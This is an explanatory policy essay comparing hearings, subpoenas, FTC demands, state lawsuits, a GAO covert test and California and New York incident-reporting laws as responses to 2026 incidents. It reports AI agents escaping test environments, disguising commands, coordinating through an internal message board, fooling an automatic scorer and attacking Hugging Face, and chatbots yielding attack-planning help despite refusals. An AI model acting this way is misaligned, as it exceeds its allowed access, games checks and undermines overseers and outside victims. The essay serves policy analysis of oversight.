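In a letter released by Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), the senator asked OpenAI for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped and done something unauthorised. He cited an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A committee could subpoena such lists from several developers for the months before and after a prominent hearing, and compare them with what each company had published.

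The most informative cases would be incidents that no victim, journalist or researcher had noticed, since a company can realistically hide only those. If developers disclosed more of these incidents, and sooner, after a competitor was questioned about a cover-up, hearings would probably be encouraging disclosure. If they disclosed fewer, or took longer, after a competitor came forward and was questioned harshly, hearings would more likely be discouraging it. The comparison would have to cover incidents of similar severity and account for any new reporting law. The hearings that Democrats have promised for 2027 may provide the first chance to make this comparison.

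## Hearings compared with investigators' orders and legal duties to report

Investigators can also demand a developer's list of unpublished incidents. In the autumn of 2026, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission both ordered OpenAI to provide evidence, which no congressional committee is publicly known to have done. California law also required developers to report serious incidents to the state, but state officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify.

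### Investigators who can compel an answer

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around 1 October, within a day or so of Josh Hawley's Senate hearing. The California Department of Justice said the subpoena was part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and a broader inquiry into other security incidents involving OpenAI's models. Bonta said that developers have a legal responsibility to stop their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. OpenAI's chief executive had just turned down Hawley's invitation, but the company told CBS News that it looked forward to giving the attorney general information.

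In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. He filed the lawsuit about seven weeks after his subpoena. OpenAI had apparently not publicly answered Hawley's September request for its records.

A lawsuit gives Bonta's lawyers more ways to get evidence, because each side in a civil case can normally demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. A judge can also order OpenAI to change its conduct, which no committee can do. But most of what the two sides exchange stays private unless someone files it in court, and a settlement could end the case before trial.

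On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its compulsory orders for documents or testimony. The demands were 50 pages long and covered internal records on security failures, privacy, safeguards and promotional material, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC also planned to send demands to third parties. The testing contractor Irregular would be an obvious recipient.

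An FTC civil investigative demand compels testimony to the agency's own investigators, normally in private. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said that the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress, which looks like a mistake. The FTC Act lets a congressional committee ask the agency for the material, but the agency must tell the company about the request. A new committee chair might get many of the companies' records sooner from the FTC than by issuing a subpoena.

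The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, so it needs evidence that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly. A break-in at another business does not fit neatly into either category. The agency's interest in marketing material suggests that it may compare what the companies promised about safety with what their records show. A congressional committee can hold a hearing without suspecting that anyone broke the law.

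Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed in a court of their own state, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026), so there are eight separate cases. The states mainly allege that ChatGPT harmed children and that OpenAI deceived adults, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they also cite AI security incidents as part of their concerns about how OpenAI manages risk.

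The eight states suing OpenAI over children's use of ChatGPT also want courts to stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that those models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. House Democrats asked OpenAI about such models in August and got no answer. A judge could order OpenAI to answer or even ban it from developing the models, though the states are far from winning either order.

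### An audit that needed no cooperation

Congress can also learn some facts without asking the companies. In the spring of 2026, its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and tried to get help planning an attack. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the audit as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, a position that did not allow her to issue a subpoena alone.

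MeriTalk reports that the investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario in which an explosive device would cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, and the companies' safeguards removed information and suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable.

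The result is alarming, but it does not show how much the chatbots contributed. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from. Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the four products, and the GAO agreed. The GAO also withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot had produced which finding, which was sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

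A company cannot prepare for a covert test. A witness can give a true but evasive answer, and a company can choose which logs to show, but neither could shape what the GAO's investigators saw. The method works only on products that outsiders can use. The GAO could not have discovered the Hugging Face attack this way, because the agents started inside OpenAI's test environment and most ran on an unreleased model. It might have more success looking for traces that agents leave on public websites, as outside researchers did when they found the German wiki.

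The GAO was also slow. It finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, about half a year after the tests. The companies may have changed their safeguards several times in that period. Hassan plans to follow the report with a hearing.

### What California requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which covers the most advanced models. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The text of the law, in the database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

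- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. This means a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
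- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to provoke such deception.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses nearly the same four triggers. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how the two laws differ.

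| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| If someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who reads the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
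| What the public may learn | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 | Anonymised totals from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal that members of the public can also use, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports. Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. The attorney general enforces the penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

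### Whether the 2026 incidents qualified

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's AI safety law. Pho (2026) reported his testimony in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

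Snow was clearly right about the first three triggers. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing published suggests damage close to a billion dollars.

The fourth trigger is harder to judge because OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and ExploitGym measured hacking. Mission Local overstates that exception when it describes SB 53 as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI has a better defence in METR's finding that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The company could argue that this neither subverted its own monitoring nor made a catastrophe materially more likely. A regulator could reasonably have asked for a report and let OpenAI make that argument.

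The incidents at Anthropic and Meta fit the law less well. Their models used an open internet connection, so they did not have to deceive their developers to get out. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force when any of these incidents happened. Its triggers are so similar that most of the incidents probably wouldn't qualify if they happened again in 2027, although the state's new office may write rules that require more information.

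Other parts of SB 53 may be more useful than its reporting rule. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The ban could cover a blog post, which the federal laws against lying to Congress normally do not. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. House Democrats had complained that OpenAI released a model without some of the safeguards its own framework required. If they were right, and the safeguards concerned catastrophic risk, Bonta could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt.

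The attorney general would first have to learn of a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

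### What a wider duty would have caught

The usefulness of a reporting law depends on how it defines an incident. The table shows a hypothetical California law that requires a report whenever a developer finds that agents got around the limits of a test environment. It applies three deadlines to two dates on which OpenAI learned something important.

| What OpenAI learned | 48 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
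|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents were using an internal service as a message board | 29 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 20 July: agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | 22 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Under either of the shorter deadlines, the state would have heard about the message board more than a week before that, while the current 15-day deadline would have fallen in the middle of the attack. The deadline makes little difference for the second date, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July anyway.

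Even a prompt report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the message board meant, and a state official reading a short description might not have either. California also had no power to stop the test.

Under both state laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never reads its logs can miss an incident and not have to report it. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until its wider search months later. On 22 August, OpenAI proposed a partial solution, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

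This was a concession from a company that had opposed a stricter state bill in 2024. OpenAI's definition would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover the German wiki incident, where agents mostly posted messages on a public site, or the warning of 27 June, when OpenAI did not yet know of any harm to an outsider.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It makes a broader request, directing officials to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" that would include the recent ones. CalMatters noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that the order revived ideas from the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including outside auditors and an emergency shutdown switch.

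The resulting report, dated 16 November, recommends wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline. It also recommends that licensed outside examiners give regulators unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could then challenge the order in court. None of this is binding, and California legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December.

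### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Newsom's office complained in a statement carried by Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CIRCIA might eventually cover some of these incidents, but its final rule is still under review. None of the three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December.

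The FRONTIER Act deals with incidents most directly. Jay Obernolte (R-California), Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and others introduced it in July. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to CFO Dive. The department could suspend or restrict a model if it found in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Whether developers would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face would depend on how the law and the department defined an incident, and using California's definition would leave the same gap.

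*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the other two bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That requirement would have done little about the summer's worst incident, the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose during testing and the main model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

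The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the 27 June alarm and asked why the test was continuing. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended to a third party, so Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for its losses. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

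### How the instruments compare

The speeds below count from 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Instrument | Can it compel? | Does the public see the result? | Speed | Technical skill | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearing | Only with a subpoena | Yes, if the hearing is open | Ten weeks | Little to hold one, a lot to question an engineer well | None |
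| California's subpoena | Yes | Rarely, unless the evidence reaches court | Ten weeks | A lot | None directly, but a lawsuit can follow |
| FTC demand | Yes | Rarely, unless a case follows | Twelve weeks | A lot | None directly, but a settlement or lawsuit can follow |
| State lawsuit | Yes, through a judge | Partly | About four months to file Bonta's, perhaps years to decide it | A lot | Penalties and court orders |
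| GAO covert test | It has no need to | Yes, without the dangerous details | About half a year from test to release | A fair amount | None |
| Incident report | Yes, if the incident qualifies | Only anonymised totals | 72 hours to 15 days after discovery | Enough to see what a report means | Penalties for failing to report |
| Voluntary commitment | No | Only what the company publishes | As fast as the company likes | Depends on who checks it | None |

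Hearings do badly on three of the five points, and in 2026 they were no faster either. Hawley's hearing and Bonta's subpoena came at almost the same time. A committee chair could have called witnesses within days of OpenAI's admission, but Congress had left for its summer break.

An open hearing is the best way to let the public watch someone answer questions. It can also cover questions that no investigator is responsible for, such as whether existing laws are adequate. For example, without Snow's admission at a public hearing, few people would have known that California's new law did not require a report of the year's best-known AI incident. OpenAI asked for a wider law twelve days later, and Newsom did the same in September. The attack gave both other reasons to act, but the hearing had shown exactly what needed changing.

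### The case for a regulator

Critics who call congressional hearings theatre could find plenty of support in the events of 2026. Members asked Anthropic's expert about immigration, and nobody from OpenAI appeared at the hearing on its agents. Mission Local wrote that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A regulator's staff, by contrast, could spend months examining the logs, compel the company to hand over missing records, and seek a penalty.

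The more thoughtful argument for a regulator is that legislators need evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A standing duty to report gives officials a steady supply of facts, including about incidents that never make the news. Hearings can't do this because a chair has to know about an incident before calling anyone to discuss it. The report also says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

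In 2024, eight members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, the stricter state bill, calling the dangers it addressed hypothetical. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret their opposition. Khanna said federal regulation would be better, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law in the two years since they opposed the bill.

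### The case for public testimony

Regulators can learn a great deal without disclosing it publicly. The FTC confirmed its investigation but declined to comment further, and California's law keeps incident reports secret. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and prevents attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, but it also makes it hard to tell how diligently a regulator is working.

People who distrust regulators also worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sits on a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget, seems more concerned with American industry leadership than with regulation. This is weak evidence of capture, since the FTC has sent the companies 50-page demands. But if the FTC dropped the investigation next year, the public might never learn why.

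Outside auditors face a milder version of the problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Newsom's experts suggested state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

The small number of experts makes independence harder still. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and none is improper. But the people who know enough to write the rules may later enforce them or work for a company that has to follow them. Public questioning by elected members, even when clumsy, involves people from outside this small group.

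Legislatures can use hearings to check on regulators as well as companies. On 27 October, a California Assembly committee questioned AI executives and experts about how SB 53 was working (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills in the next session. Executives may take an invitation to testify more seriously when it comes from a legislature with a record of passing AI laws.

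### The case for voluntary commitments

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies chose a statement of principles rather than a regulator or testimony. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it at the White House. It commits their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News. In Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, lawyers at WilmerHale described this approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

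Trump argues that regulation would slow American companies while China catches up. A better argument for voluntary measures is that developers understand their own systems and can change a test overnight, whereas CIRCIA's reporting rules have taken years. Even Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois, who wrote state AI laws, accept part of this argument. On 4 September they asked the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing AI development, because they expected AI to advance faster than government could act. But they wanted third parties to verify the framework and said it should not replace legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

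The White House commitment most obviously lacks verification. OpenAI's internal controls raised an alarm on 27 June, but no outsider could question the advice to continue testing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September, Bauer-Kahan said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework".

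Some of the signatories also want more than voluntary rules. On 30 November Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments, put outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt models that are too powerful to contain easily. Hours later, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Their support is partly self-interested, because large developers can afford rules that would burden smaller rivals, but it still weakens the claim that the industry regards binding rules as unworkable.

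In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary of reported incidents, which will be an early test of the state's approach. If the summary lists no incidents for a year in which three developers' models broke into other organisations' systems, legislators will have good reason to question both the officials and the companies in public.
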